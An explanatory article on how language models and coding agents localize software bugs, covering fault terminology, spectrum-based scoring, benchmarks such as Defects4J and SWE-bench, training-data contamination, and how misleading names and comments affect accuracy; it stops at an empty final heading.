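# Why language models misplace bugs when they debug code

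## What does it mean to find a bug, and how is it measured?

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and changing its code to fix the problem. Programmers used to do nearly all of this by hand, but they now delegate much of it to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and source code to respond in text. A programmer may paste a faulty function into a prompt and ask what is wrong with it. They may also run a coding agent on a whole repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. In both cases, the model has to decide where the bug is before it can repair it, and it often picks the wrong place. It marks a correct line as faulty, patches a symptom, repeats the user's mistaken guess, or rewrites code that worked. Measuring these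 mistakes requires a definition of the bug's correct location and a way to score answers against it.

### Faults, failures and root causes

The Python program below takes a string of doses separated by semicolons and computes their mean.

```
 1  def parse_doses(text):
 2      doses = []
 3      for field in text.split(";"):
 4          if field.isdigit():
 5              doses.append(float(field))
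 6      return doses
 7
 8  def mean_dose(text):
 9      doses = parse_doses(text)
10      return sum(doses) / len(doses)
```

For the input "2;4", the program correctly returns 3.0. For "2.5;3.5", it crashes on line 10 with a division by zero, but the bug is on line 4. The check there is meant to skip empty fields, but `isdigit` accepts only strings made up entirely of digits, so the check also skips "2.5" and "3.5" because of their decimal points. The first function then returns an empty list, and the second divides by its length.

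The *failure* is the visible wrong behaviour, here the crash. The *fault*, or bug, is the wrong code, here the condition on line 4. The *root cause* is the first point at which the program's state or logic goes wrong, which is when line 4 rejects "2.5". The empty list, the zero length and the error message naming line 10 are symptoms that follow from it.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), a standard reference for these terms, places an *error* between fault and failure. An error is a wrong internal state that may or may not become visible outside the program. A fault that produces no error on a given run is dormant, as line 4 is for "2;4". A fault that does produce an error is active, but the output can still be correct. *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2007) gives the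 example of a function that is meant to sort fractions but swaps only their numerators. On the input 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, the first swap corrupts the list, but later swaps happen to undo this and the output is correctly sorted.

*Fault localization* means finding the code that must change for the failure to disappear for the right reason. A change can stop a failure without fixing its cause. For example, someone who trusts the error message could make line 10 return 0 whenever the list is empty. The crash would stop, but the program would report a mean dose of 0 where the answer is 3. It would also still return 2.0 for "2;2.5", which is wrong but never caused a crash.

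In the dose program, the crash and the fault are six lines apart. In real software they are often in different places, and the gap can be much wider. *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (2020) examined 43 publicly catalogued security vulnerabilities and found that developers had patched around 44% of them somewhere other than the crash location.

### Debugging before language models

The textbook *Why Programs Fail* (2009) describes debugging as reasoning backward from the failure to the defect. This means reproducing the failure, narrowing down where it could come from, forming a hypothesis and testing it. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller applies these steps to a small program that should sort its arguments but, given 11 and 14, prints 0 and 11.

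Zeller first confirms that the printed zero is really in the program's memory and does not come from the printing code. Suspicion then falls on the sorting function, so the next hypothesis is that everything is correct until that function starts. If so, the function should receive the list 11, 14 and the size 2. A debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its variables, shows that it receives 11, 14, 0 and the size 3. The hypothesis is therefore wrong, and the sorting function is no longer the suspect. Zeller then sets the size to 2 by hand in the paused program, and the output is correct. Finally, Zeller traces the size to the line that calls the sorting function, which passes a number that is one too large. Correcting that line removes the failure.

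Each hypothesis led to a prediction that an experiment could contradict, and one experiment showed that a prediction was wrong. Without that experiment, a programmer could have spent hours rewriting a sorting function that had no bug.

Software can take over part of the narrowing. *Spectrum-based fault localization* runs a set of tests, records which lines each test executes, and gives high suspicion scores to lines that failing tests run often and passing tests seldom. A widely used formula for the score is the Ochiai coefficient, which Abreu and colleagues took over from molecular biology:

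```
score = e_f / sqrt( (e_f + n_f) × (e_f + e_p) )
```

For a given line, e_f is the number of failing tests that execute it, n_f the number of failing tests that do not, and e_p the number of passing tests that execute it. The first bracket is therefore the total number of failing tests, and the second is the number of tests of either kind that reach the line. A line gets the full score of 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does. With 2 failing and 8 passing tests, the scores come out like this:

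| Tests that execute the line | e_f | n_f | e_p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both failing, one passing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82 |
| One failing, none passing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71 |
| All ten | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 / √(2 × 10) = 0.45 |
| Passing tests only | 0 | 2 | 1 to 8 | 0 |

Suppose the ten tests belong to the dose program, and that the eight passing tests use whole numbers while the two failing tests use only decimals. Every test executes line 4, the faulty line, so it scores 0.45, as do lines 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10. Line 5 scores 0 because no failing test executes it, so the method rules out only one of the seven lines.

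This weakness is general because the score depends on which lines run, and many faults change only the values those lines compute. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *SEMLOC* with a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities but adds the largest number to each entry instead of subtracting it. Small inputs still give the right answer and large ones overflow, but all four tests run the same lines in the same order. Yang and colleagues also assembled 809 real Python bugs, and even the best formula for spectrum-based localization failed to rank the faulty line first for 83.8% of them. These bugs come from a collection of single-statement fixes, so wrong operators and constants are probably overrepresented, but such mistakes are not rare.

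### What a language model does instead

A language model can suggest where a bug is, or write a patch, without running any code. It reads the program, usually a description of the problem, and perhaps a failing test or a stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when the program crashed). Because it reads the code, it can use knowledge that a record of executed lines doesn't contain, such as the fact that `isdigit` returns false for "2.5".

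The drawback is that a fluent explanation may have nothing to do with the fault. For the probability function, Yang and colleagues list three statements a model might make, all of which look equally plausible. One, that the input should not be empty, is true but irrelevant. Another, that every result should lie between 0 and 1, is also true but describes a downstream symptom. Only the third, that no number should be positive after the subtraction, leads to the faulty line.

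A model's accuracy depends heavily on how much information it receives. In the same experiments, models that received only the function ranked the faulty line first in 50.0% of programs. When they also received the tests, the error messages and the other inputs used by the paper's own tool, they did so in 82.0%. Accuracy figures for "finding bugs" are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each model was given.

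Tests also differ in how many turns the model gets. In *one-shot prompting*, here meaning one question and one answer, the model sees nothing of the program beyond what is in the prompt. Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested four models roughly this way in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*. Each model received a Java source file, in some runs with a bug report, and had to list the faulty lines. It could not open a second file or run a test. If the fault had been in a function defined elsewhere, the model could only have guessed.

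*From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) uses a coding agent whose only tool is a command line. Through it, the model can search the repository, read and edit files, and run tests, for up to 250 steps. An agent differs from a fixed pipeline in that the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. The repair system Agentless, for example, is a fixed pipeline that always calls a model to locate the bug, then to repair it, then to validate the repair. On one benchmark of Python projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna agent took an average of 12 steps per task and DeepSeek-v4 Flash took 44.

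An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its reasoning, actions and tool results on one task. Shi and colleagues read 40 trajectories in which the agent had no outside hints about the bug's location. In 30 of them, the agent began by searching for a name that appeared in the bug report or the failing test. In seven it opened a file that the report pointed to, and in three it guessed the name of the faulty class from the name of the test. In 13 of the 40, it revised its choice of location after reading further. An agent can therefore carry out Zeller's whole routine, including the experiments, but nothing requires it to.

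### Scoring the answer

A researcher can score where an answer points or what a patch does.

Early studies often measured how much of a program a programmer could skip by following a ranking of suspect code. Abreu and colleagues reported that their method let programmers skip about 80% of the code on average, but their test programs were small. In a program of 100,000 lines, the remaining 20% would still be 20,000 lines to read.

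Recent work mostly uses *Top-N accuracy*, the share of bugs for which a correct location appears among a method's first N suggestions. If the first suggestion is right for 40 bugs out of 100, and at least one of the first five is right for 65, Top-1 accuracy is 40% and Top-5 accuracy is 65%. The figure depends heavily on whether a location means a file, a function or a line. If a model places the bug at line 10 of the dose program, it has the right file but the wrong function and line. If it had chosen line 5, it would have had the right function too.

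The usual rule for counting a bug as found is lenient. *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018) counts a bug as localized if any suspicious line matches any known faulty line. Many repairs require finding more than one line. In *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (2016), Pearson, Campos and colleagues cite a figure of 76% for the share of real bug fixes that span several statements, and they report separate results for finding one faulty statement, half of them, or all. Xiao and colleagues similarly distinguish exact matches, where the model names every faulty line, from partial matches.

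Agents rarely produce a ranked list, so researchers have to infer from an agent's behaviour which location it has identified. Shi and colleagues count an agent as having reached the right place once it inspects a file that the *reference patch*, the known correct fix, modifies. An agent can do this without understanding what is wrong in the file. Researchers measure the edits themselves with edit precision, the share of a model's edited lines that were needed to fix the fault, and bug recall, the share of a program's faults that the edits fix.

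None of these measures checks the model's explanation, so a model can name the right line for a bad reason and still score a hit. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) distinguishes a suspicious location from an account of how the failing run departs from the passing ones. Its tool builds such an account by finding observations that separate failing runs from passing ones and listing them in the order they occur before the failure. The tool verifies that each observation separates the two groups of runs, but not that one observation causes the next.

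The other approach is to run the patched program without checking where the model located the bug. The *resolve rate* is the share of tasks in which the model's patch passes hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, so it equals the resolve rate when each task gets one attempt and is judged by hidden tests. Both measures count *plausible* patches, which pass the available tests but may still be incorrect. Both also vary somewhat by chance. Shi and colleagues ran each task only once per setting because repeated runs cost too much, and Xiao and colleagues got different sets of faulty lines from identical prompts even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

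### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with known answers. In fault localization, researchers used to know the answers because they had planted the faults themselves, typically by altering one operator or constant in a working program. To check whether planted faults were good enough, Pearson and colleagues repeated ten published comparisons between localization techniques. They confirmed seven of the results on 3,242 artificial faults but none on 323 real faults, where each result either reversed or became insignificant. This is a strong reason to prefer bugs that real developers made and fixed, and the benchmarks that matter most for language models consist of such bugs.

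**Defects4J** is a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the fixed code and tests that expose the failure. Version 1.2.0 has 395 bugs from six projects, and version 3.0.1 has 854. In localization studies, the model usually starts from a failing test.

Each task in **SWE-bench Verified** starts from a bug report in ordinary language. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes the parent collection, SWE-bench, as 2,294 tasks from 12 widely used Python repositories, each built on an issue reported on GitHub. The model gets the issue and the repository, but no test that reproduces the failure. Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which human reviewers checked, and its main measure is the resolve rate.

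**SWE-bench Pro** has larger repairs than SWE-bench Verified. In the subset of 221 Pro bugs that Shi and colleagues used, the reference patch changes 3.85 files on average, compared with 1.25 in Verified, and 82.8% of patches change more than one file, compared with 14.2%. The Pro subset comes from repositories whose licences restrict reuse, which should make contamination (the presence of the problems or their solutions in a model's training data) less likely.

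In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, which had curated the benchmark, recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro because it had found contamination and defective tests. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. A low resolve rate on those tasks is therefore partly due to faulty tests.

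### Why the true location is partly a convention

All location scores need a correct answer to compare against, and that answer comes from the developers' fix. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) follows the common practice of defining the faulty elements as those that the developers' patch modifies or deletes. If the patch replaces `return NaN` with `return INF`, the line with `return NaN` is the fault, which is reasonable in a case this simple.

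It is harder to say which line contains the bug when the fix only adds code, because every existing line may be correct. Shi and colleagues found that the reference patch consists purely of insertions for 20.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 28.8% of those in Defects4J. Missing code has no line number, so researchers pick a neighbouring line, usually the one right after the insertion. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) also accepts the line before the insertion, but counts either line only if it belongs to the same block of code as the insertion. Whether a model's answer counts as correct can therefore depend on which rule is used.

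Even with a rule in place, the developers may have chosen one of several good places for the fix. In the Defects4J bug Closure-15, a function that runs a series of independent checks is missing one. Pearson and colleagues point out that the developer could have inserted it before the first check, between the first and the second, or after the second, where the developer did put it. For every real fault of this kind, they identified by hand every place the missing code could go and accepted any of them. Few studies do this. *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) reports that a repair tool produced a correct patch for another Defects4J bug, Lang-35, at a different location from the developers' fix. *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* counts 38 vulnerabilities as successes, and in 15 of them the patch was equivalent to the developers' but in a place they had not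 changed.

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so what counts as the fault depends on someone's judgment. In a benchmark, whoever wrote the fix makes that judgment.

Shi and colleagues measured how often successful repairs of the same bug differ. They compared patches in cases where the same model had successfully repaired the same bug at least twice under different conditions. The patches changed different lines in 39.3% of 1,095 cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% of 1,851 cases on Defects4J. They changed different files in 11.6% and 9.9% of cases, respectively. These percentages probably overstate the share of bugs with several valid repairs, because success only meant passing the tests, and a patch counted as different even if it just edited a few unnecessary lines. Still, a model that misses the official line may well have found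 another good place for the repair. Missing the official file is stronger evidence of a mistake, because successful repairs changed different files in only about one case in ten.

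## How often do current models find the faulty code?

When a bug report describes the failure, a good 2026 localization tool ranks a correct file first in about four out of five cases, even in a large project. It does only about half as well at finding the right section of code within the file. In programs of a dozen lines, the newest models find the faulty line almost every time. Without a bug report, agents miss most of the bugs that developers later fix.

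### From the file to the line

The figures for large projects come from *SHERLOC* (2026), which presents a tool that uses a language model to search a repository, then passes suspect locations and a diagnosis to a repair agent. With Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the tool took an average of 4.7 turns per task on SWE-bench Verified. On average, its first suggestion included 81.27% of the files in the reference patch. This average could not reach 100% because the first suggestion names only one file and some reference patches change several.

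The tool did much worse on chunks, the smaller stretches of code inside a file. It found 41.28% of the correct chunks, and 53.47% of the chunks it suggested were correct. Successful repairs of the same bug often change different lines, so some of the "wrong" chunks may have been reasonable places for a fix. It's unclear how much of the gap this explains.

Studies of how well models find individual faulty lines mostly use short programs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on beginners' programs averaging about 35 lines. They took 503 programs from each of three collections: Codeflaws and Condefects, which come from public contest sites, and BugT, which comes from a Beijing university's internal exercise site. For comparison, they ran spectrum-based localization and *mutation-based fault localization*, which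 makes small changes to a program, reruns the tests after each one, and flags the lines where a change affects a failing test. The table gives Top-1 and Top-5 accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | Codeflaws (C) | Condefects (Java) | BugT (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 19.7% / 57.9% | 62.0% / 81.3% | 57.5% / 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.9% / 55.7% | 57.7% / 79.7% | 49.3% / 84.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.6% / 17.7% | 3.8% / 26.0% | 8.0% / 29.2% |
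| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | 2.6% / 21.1% | 0.0% / 33.8% | 0.2% / 4.0% |
| Mutation-based (Ochiai) | 0.6% / 14.9% | 16.7% / 59.6% | 0.4% / 26.8% |

The two strongest models, both released in early 2025, beat the older methods by a wide margin. Spectrum-based localization probably did so badly because most tests run most of the lines, as in the dose program. But some weaker models did worse than mutation-based localization, which ranked the faulty line first in more Condefects programs than Llama 2, Code Llama, ChatGLM3 or ChatGLM4 did. With five guesses, it also beat Llama 3 and, narrowly, GPT-3.5-Turbo (300 programs to 290). Accuracy was lower on harder exercises. Within five guesses, o3 found the fault in 91 of the hundred easiest Condefects programs but only 71 of the hundred hardest.

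These models saw only the program and had to guess from the code what the exercise had asked for. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 faults in correct solutions to programming puzzles, one fault per program, and gave newer models each puzzle's description along with the faulty code. Without running any code, Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 named the faulty line in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases. They still named it in more than 96% of cases after the researchers rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour.

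Better models only partly explain the jump from 60% to 99%. The faulty programs had a median length of 12 to 14 lines, and the models were given an exact description of what the code should do and told that it had exactly one bug. Each bug was also a single edit to one expression, such as a wrong operator or a number off by one. Programmers debugging an application rarely have any of these advantages.

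Bugs are harder to find in real project code. Xiao and colleagues tested models from November 2024 to April 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Defects4J. The models often named some of the faulty lines but not all, and did better when they also received the bug report. The study compared them with PMD, which checks code against fixed rules, and LineDef, a neural network that predicts risky lines. Neither runs tests, as spectrum-based and mutation-based localization do, so the study doesn't show whether language models beat those methods on real projects.

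### From the symptom to the cause

In all of these experiments, the model is told that something is wrong, and in most of them it is also told what. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that help. It uses 200 bugs from 200 open-source web applications, and each bug appears only after a particular series of user actions. The agent gets the source code, a running copy of the application, a browser, and a brief request to look for problems in one part of the application, such as board sharing in Focalboard, a project-management tool. A second agent then uses the repaired application in the browser to check that the target bug is gone and that nearby features still work.

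In the Focalboard task, a user shares a project board with a colleague, but the board never appears in the colleague's sidebar. Reproducing the failure takes nine steps and two accounts. It happens because the code that adds a member saves the membership but doesn't file the board under the member's default sidebar category. The fix is a single function call.

The best of 15 agents, xAI's Grok 4.6 in the Cursor coding tool, passed 59.0% of the tasks, and nine passed fewer than half. To see where agents fail, Yao and colleagues split each trajectory into five stages and averaged the results over 14 agents:

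| Stage reached | Share of all trajectories | Share of those that reached the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Found the feature that contains the bug | 75.4% | |
| Identified the buggy behaviour | 50.0% | 66% |
| Identified the root cause | 43.8% | 88% |
| Fixed the target bug | 41.0% | 94% |
| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% | over 99% |

Most failures happen before diagnosis begins. About a quarter of trajectories never reach the right feature, and another quarter reach it but don't recognize the bug. In one task, Grok 4.6 repaired phone numbers, addresses and notifications on a profile page but never tried the photo upload, where the bug was. On the Focalboard task, Claude Opus 5 saw the empty sidebar but treated it as intended because the existing tests expected no change there.

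Misdiagnosis accounts for a further loss of 6.2 percentage points. GLM 5.3 Flash, for example, found garbled ampersands in a search engine's suggestions but wrongly traced them to the code that encodes queries in the browser. The server had caused them by escaping the text for HTML. The figures for the first three stages are less certain than those for the last two because they depend on GPT-5.6 Luna's reading of each trajectory. The last two rely on browser checks, which were at least 99% accurate on versions known to be broken or fixed.

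Yao and colleagues also gave five of the agents a detailed description of the bug and the expected behaviour. Their pass rates, which had ranged from 35.0% to 51.5%, rose to about 96%. The agents still had to find the responsible code themselves, so finding it was rarely the obstacle once they knew the symptom. This result may not carry over to other software, since Yao and colleagues chose bugs that are hard to find but obvious once seen.

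### The bugs agents find on their own

Agents that search for bugs without any hint do report real ones, but mostly not the ones that developers fix. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 existing bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It then had agents look for bugs in the old versions. A single agent session per repository found fewer than 1% of these bugs. When *PROBE* split the repositories into 740 smaller audits, the best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8%. In every run, at most 8.1% of the agent's findings matched a bug on the list.

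A report can describe the right bug but point to the wrong line, so scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. Each finding must include a file, a range of lines, a code snippet and a description. A filter first compares findings with known bugs and discards pairs that have nothing in common. Overlapping lines are only one of six kinds of similarity that can keep a pair. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges whether fixing the root cause of one bug would also resolve the other. A finding with the wrong line numbers can therefore count as correct if it describes the right cause. On pairs labelled by experts, this procedure matched their labels with 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall.

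The list of known bugs also contains errors. Paina and colleagues had an agent review the list, and it rejected 8.5% of the entries, sometimes because the bug was not at the stated location. In a sample of 100 entries, human reviewers rejected 12 and the agent rejected 17, but both rejected only six of the same entries. The researchers kept the whole list because the two reviews agreed little better than chance. Errors on this scale cannot explain why the best run missed four-fifths of the bugs.

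The match rate was low, but the findings that didn't match could still be real bugs. A panel of models, which had to demonstrate each bug on real input, confirmed about 85% of a sample of findings. That figure is probably somewhat high. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The researchers estimate that even a perfect bug finder would have matched the list only 26% to 47% of the time, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs for years.

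The two groups of bugs differ in kind:

| Type of bug | Agents' findings | Maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Unhandled boundary value, such as an empty list | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |

Agents tend to notice mistakes that are visible in a line of existing code. Maintainers more often add missing code, and an absent branch is hard to notice unless one knows the program should support that input. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a specific environment (10.8% against 4.7% for agents) or that a person has to see on screen (3.8% against 0.7%). The faults that Daxerer and colleagues planted were mostly wrong operators, numbers and variables. The near-perfect scores they reported therefore come from faults much like those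 agents are most inclined to notice.

### How much of a good score is memory?

Most benchmark bugs come from popular open-source projects whose fixes are public, so a model may have seen the answer during training. If it memorized the fix, it has much less searching to do. This possible exposure is one reason OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured what models remember about these tasks. Human experts divided each bug report into small pieces, ordered from vague to specific. The model first saw only the task's identifier and a few of the vague pieces, and it had no access to the repository, the reference patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer against the hidden solution for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed. They then either disclosed another piece or asked the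 model for more concrete evidence. They graded how much the model had recalled: nothing, the affected files or symbols, the logic of the repair, or the actual patch or tests.

Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The first figure probably overstates how much the models had memorized. An identifier such as `django__django-11999` includes the project's name, and someone who knows Django well could guess the right file from a vague description without having seen the bug. General knowledge is much less likely to explain recall of the changed lines or the contents of a test.

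To test whether this familiarity raises scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories without changing what the programs do. They consistently renamed files, classes and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reworded the reports, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the fault. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash dropping from 72.8% to 66.8% and GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming had the largest effect of the four changes. The researchers categorised the actions of two models and found that more than 80% of the extra actions on disguised repositories went into exploring the code. In one Django task, the agent produced the same patch for both versions but took 37 actions on the original and 217 on the disguised one.

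Unfamiliar names could also make code harder to understand for a model that had never seen it, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the earlier drop came from lost familiarity. This evidence is thin because it comes from one model that solved only about 19 of the tasks.

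*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to identify and remove the contaminated tasks. It first tests whether a model can complete rare snippets from a repository, a sign that the model was trained on that repository. It then checks whether the fix was still in the repository's code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, the model has probably seen the fix. On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025, removing the suspect tasks lowered the resolve rates of the top ten entries by between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original values.

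Part of that drop comes from the remaining tasks being harder on average, not from memory. The leading entry had solved 394 of all 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 that remained (74.7%). If it had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, the harder mix alone would have lowered its score to 76.3%, which is more than half of the fall. On tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, all ten entries dropped by more than 20%, but at most 25 such tasks remained. Wu and colleagues found that the overall drop shrank from 42.5% for the best entry using a 2023 model to 5.2% for one using a 2025 model, so newer models seem to depend less on having seen the fix.

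Results from other benchmarks also suggest that memory isn't the main source of good scores. BugT's programs were never on the public internet, and o3 did about as well on them as on Condefects. The lowest scores came from Codeflaws, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo could describe one of its exercises when given only the exercise's number. In the study by Paina and colleagues, the training cutoff was published for seven models, and all seven cutoffs fell within the 18 months of fixes. A model working from memory should have found more of the bugs that maintainers fixed early in that period than of those fixed later, but the researchers detected no such difference.

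A model that remembers a fix may still put it in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all of the top ten entries failed even though the models had probably seen the patch. In 16 of them, the models failed because they didn't locate the bug. One of these required a single-line change to a function called `_get_timezone_name`, but the model edited `_prepare_tzname_delta` instead.

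### What a resolve rate says about location

A resolved task doesn't show that the agent found the root cause, because weak tests can accept a patch that only hides the symptom.

Solving a task also doesn't show that the bug was hard to find. Wu and colleagues looked at 61 tasks that all of the top ten entries solved, although the models had probably not seen the fix. The reference patch changed a single file in 49 of these tasks, and in 35 the bug report described a specific case that triggers the bug. In 21, the report included a hint about the solution. For example, one reporter suggested raising a `ValueError`, which is exactly what the developers' patch does.

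An unresolved task is harder to interpret because the agent may have looked in the wrong place, or found the right file and misunderstood what was wrong there. Shi and colleagues tested how closely location and repair are linked by giving agents the output of six localization tools, in 18 combinations of tool and model. The resolve rate fell in 17 of them, and the changes ranged from a loss of 4.45 percentage points to a gain of 0.40. More accurate tools did not consistently lead to more repairs. A model with a higher resolve rate is therefore not necessarily better at finding bugs.

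## Which features of the shown code lead a model to the wrong line?

Misleading names, misleading comments and unused code don't affect what a program does, but they can change which line a language model identifies as the bug. The bug's position in the prompt can also change the model's answer. These effects looked very large in models from 2024 and early 2025, probably partly because of how researchers measured them. In a better-controlled 2026 experiment with coding agents, rewriting the code lowered the resolve rate by at most 6.7 percentage points.

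### The same fault in a changed program

In *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* (2025), Haroon, Gill and colleagues planted single-line faults in 637 Python and 670 Java programs, which averaged about 250 lines. Each fault was one of four kinds: a loop with the wrong end point, a misplaced `return`, a swapped Boolean operator, or a swapped arithmetic operator. The researchers gave nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, each faulty program and a description of what it should do, and asked them to name the faulty line. They discarded programs whose fault no model found, because the description might have been too vague to reveal it.

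For each fault a model found, the researchers changed the program without altering its behaviour and asked the same model again, with no record of the first exchange. The model under test wrote the misleading names, comments and unused code itself.

| Change to the program | Example | Share of faults found again |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | `count` becomes `index` | 28.7% |
| Misleading comments | "Summon ancient dragons" | 24.6% |
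| Unused code | `if(False): x = 5` | 18.5% |
| Misleading names and comments | | 22.7% |
| All three | | 15.8% |
| Functions in a different order (Java only) | | about 17% |

On average, the models lost 81% of the faults they had found. An expanded 2026 version of the study, with ten models and 750,013 tasks, found a 78% loss. The detailed figures here come from the 2025 version, which had about 575,000 tasks.

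Haroon and colleagues illustrate the effect with the N-Queens puzzle, where the goal is to find every way to place N queens on an N×N board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The program fills the board one column at a time. Before placing a queen, it checks the row and the two diagonals to the left for other queens. The planted fault is in the loop that checks the lower diagonal. The loop runs over `range(row, n-1, 1)` instead of `range(row, n, 1)`, so it never checks the bottom row. On a 4×4 board, a queen in the bottom left corner attacks the square diagonally above it, but the program treats that square as safe.

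GPT-4o correctly identified this line. The researchers then renamed the function `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a misleading comment that described the safety check as counting the queens on the board. Given the same description and question, GPT-4o missed the loop and blamed `result.append(list())`, which is in the code that stores finished solutions.

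The example is weak evidence that the changes misled GPT-4o. As printed, the line it blamed stores an empty list instead of the solution, which would also be a bug. The printed program omits some code, so this line may be abbreviated too. But if GPT-4o saw the line in this form, its second answer was at least partly right. One answer before the changes and one after also can't show that the changes caused the new answer, since the model might have answered differently the second time without them.

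### How much of the loss comes from the changes?

The same doubt applies to the whole study. Haroon and colleagues retested only the faults that a model had already found, and they report no second run on the unchanged programs. Some of the first answers were probably lucky, and luck doesn't repeat reliably. If p is a model's chance of finding a particular fault in one attempt, then a second attempt on exactly the same programs gives

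```
share found again = mean(p²) / mean(p)
```

where both means run over all the faults. In the study, the models found 26% of faults on the first attempt, counting only faults that at least one model found. If p were 0.26 for every fault, a model would find only 26% of its successes again, an apparent loss of 74% with no change to the programs. Real faults vary in difficulty, which reduces the loss. A model that always finds 10% of the faults and has an 18% chance with each of the others also starts at about 26%, but it would appear to lose 51%. If a model's answers never varied, it would lose nothing. The study doesn't show where between these cases its models fall, though Xiao and colleagues got varying answers from identical prompts even with randomness set to zero.

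First-attempt accuracy was especially low for some kinds of fault and for the smaller models:

| Planted fault (Python / Java) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arithmetic operator | 85.8% / 73.3% | 68.2% / 15.4% | 37.1% / 11.5% |
| Misplaced `return` | 83.3% / 70.8% | 74.6% / 36.4% | 17.3% / 6.9% |
| Wrong loop end point | 16.0% / 42.2% | 14.4% / 37.5% | 7.8% / 8.3% |
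| Swapped Boolean operator | 9.9% / 48.8% | 6.9% / 13.6% | 3.3% / 6.1% |

The study contains evidence that the changes themselves make faults harder to find. The researchers applied each type of change between one and eight times per program. In Python, the share of faults found again fell from 43.0% with one change to 27.6% with eight, and in Java it fell from 14.8% to 6.7%. Chance alone would have produced the same share regardless of the number of changes.

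But the decline is only about 2.2 percentage points per added change in Python and 1.2 in Java. Extending those trends back to zero changes gives roughly 45% and 16%, far below 100%. Either the first change does more damage than later ones, so the trends shouldn't be extended this way, or the models would have missed most of these faults in unchanged programs too. The Java figures also make the result for reordered functions less striking, because the models lost 83% of their successes after reordering and about 85% after a single change of another kind.

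The scoring method may account for some of the lost accuracy. The researchers compared the line number a model gave with the recorded one, so a model that recognized the fault but miscounted the lines would have failed. Adding unused code pushes later lines down, so there are more lines to count. Renaming variables doesn't change the line numbers, and it reduced accuracy the least. One model, QwQ-32B, sometimes gave line numbers beyond the end of the program. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, but miscounting would also explain it.

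Retesting only successes also misses any faults a model finds only after the change. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a test where models wrote assertions, which are statements that check the behaviour of a hardware design. When the researchers replaced the names in the designs with neutral ones, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite lost 19.5% of the answers it had got right. Its overall accuracy still rose by 9.8 percentage points, because it gained more correct answers than it lost.

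The averages in the fault-finding study are also a poor guide to how the best models perform. Four of the nine models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by the standards of 2025. Haroon and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 and the Qwen models lost the most and that Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini lost less, but they show the size of each model's loss only in a chart. The newer models that Daxerer and colleagues tested still named the faulty line in more than 96% of cases after behaviour-preserving changes, although the programs were only about a dozen lines long.

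### Repeated runs with newer agents

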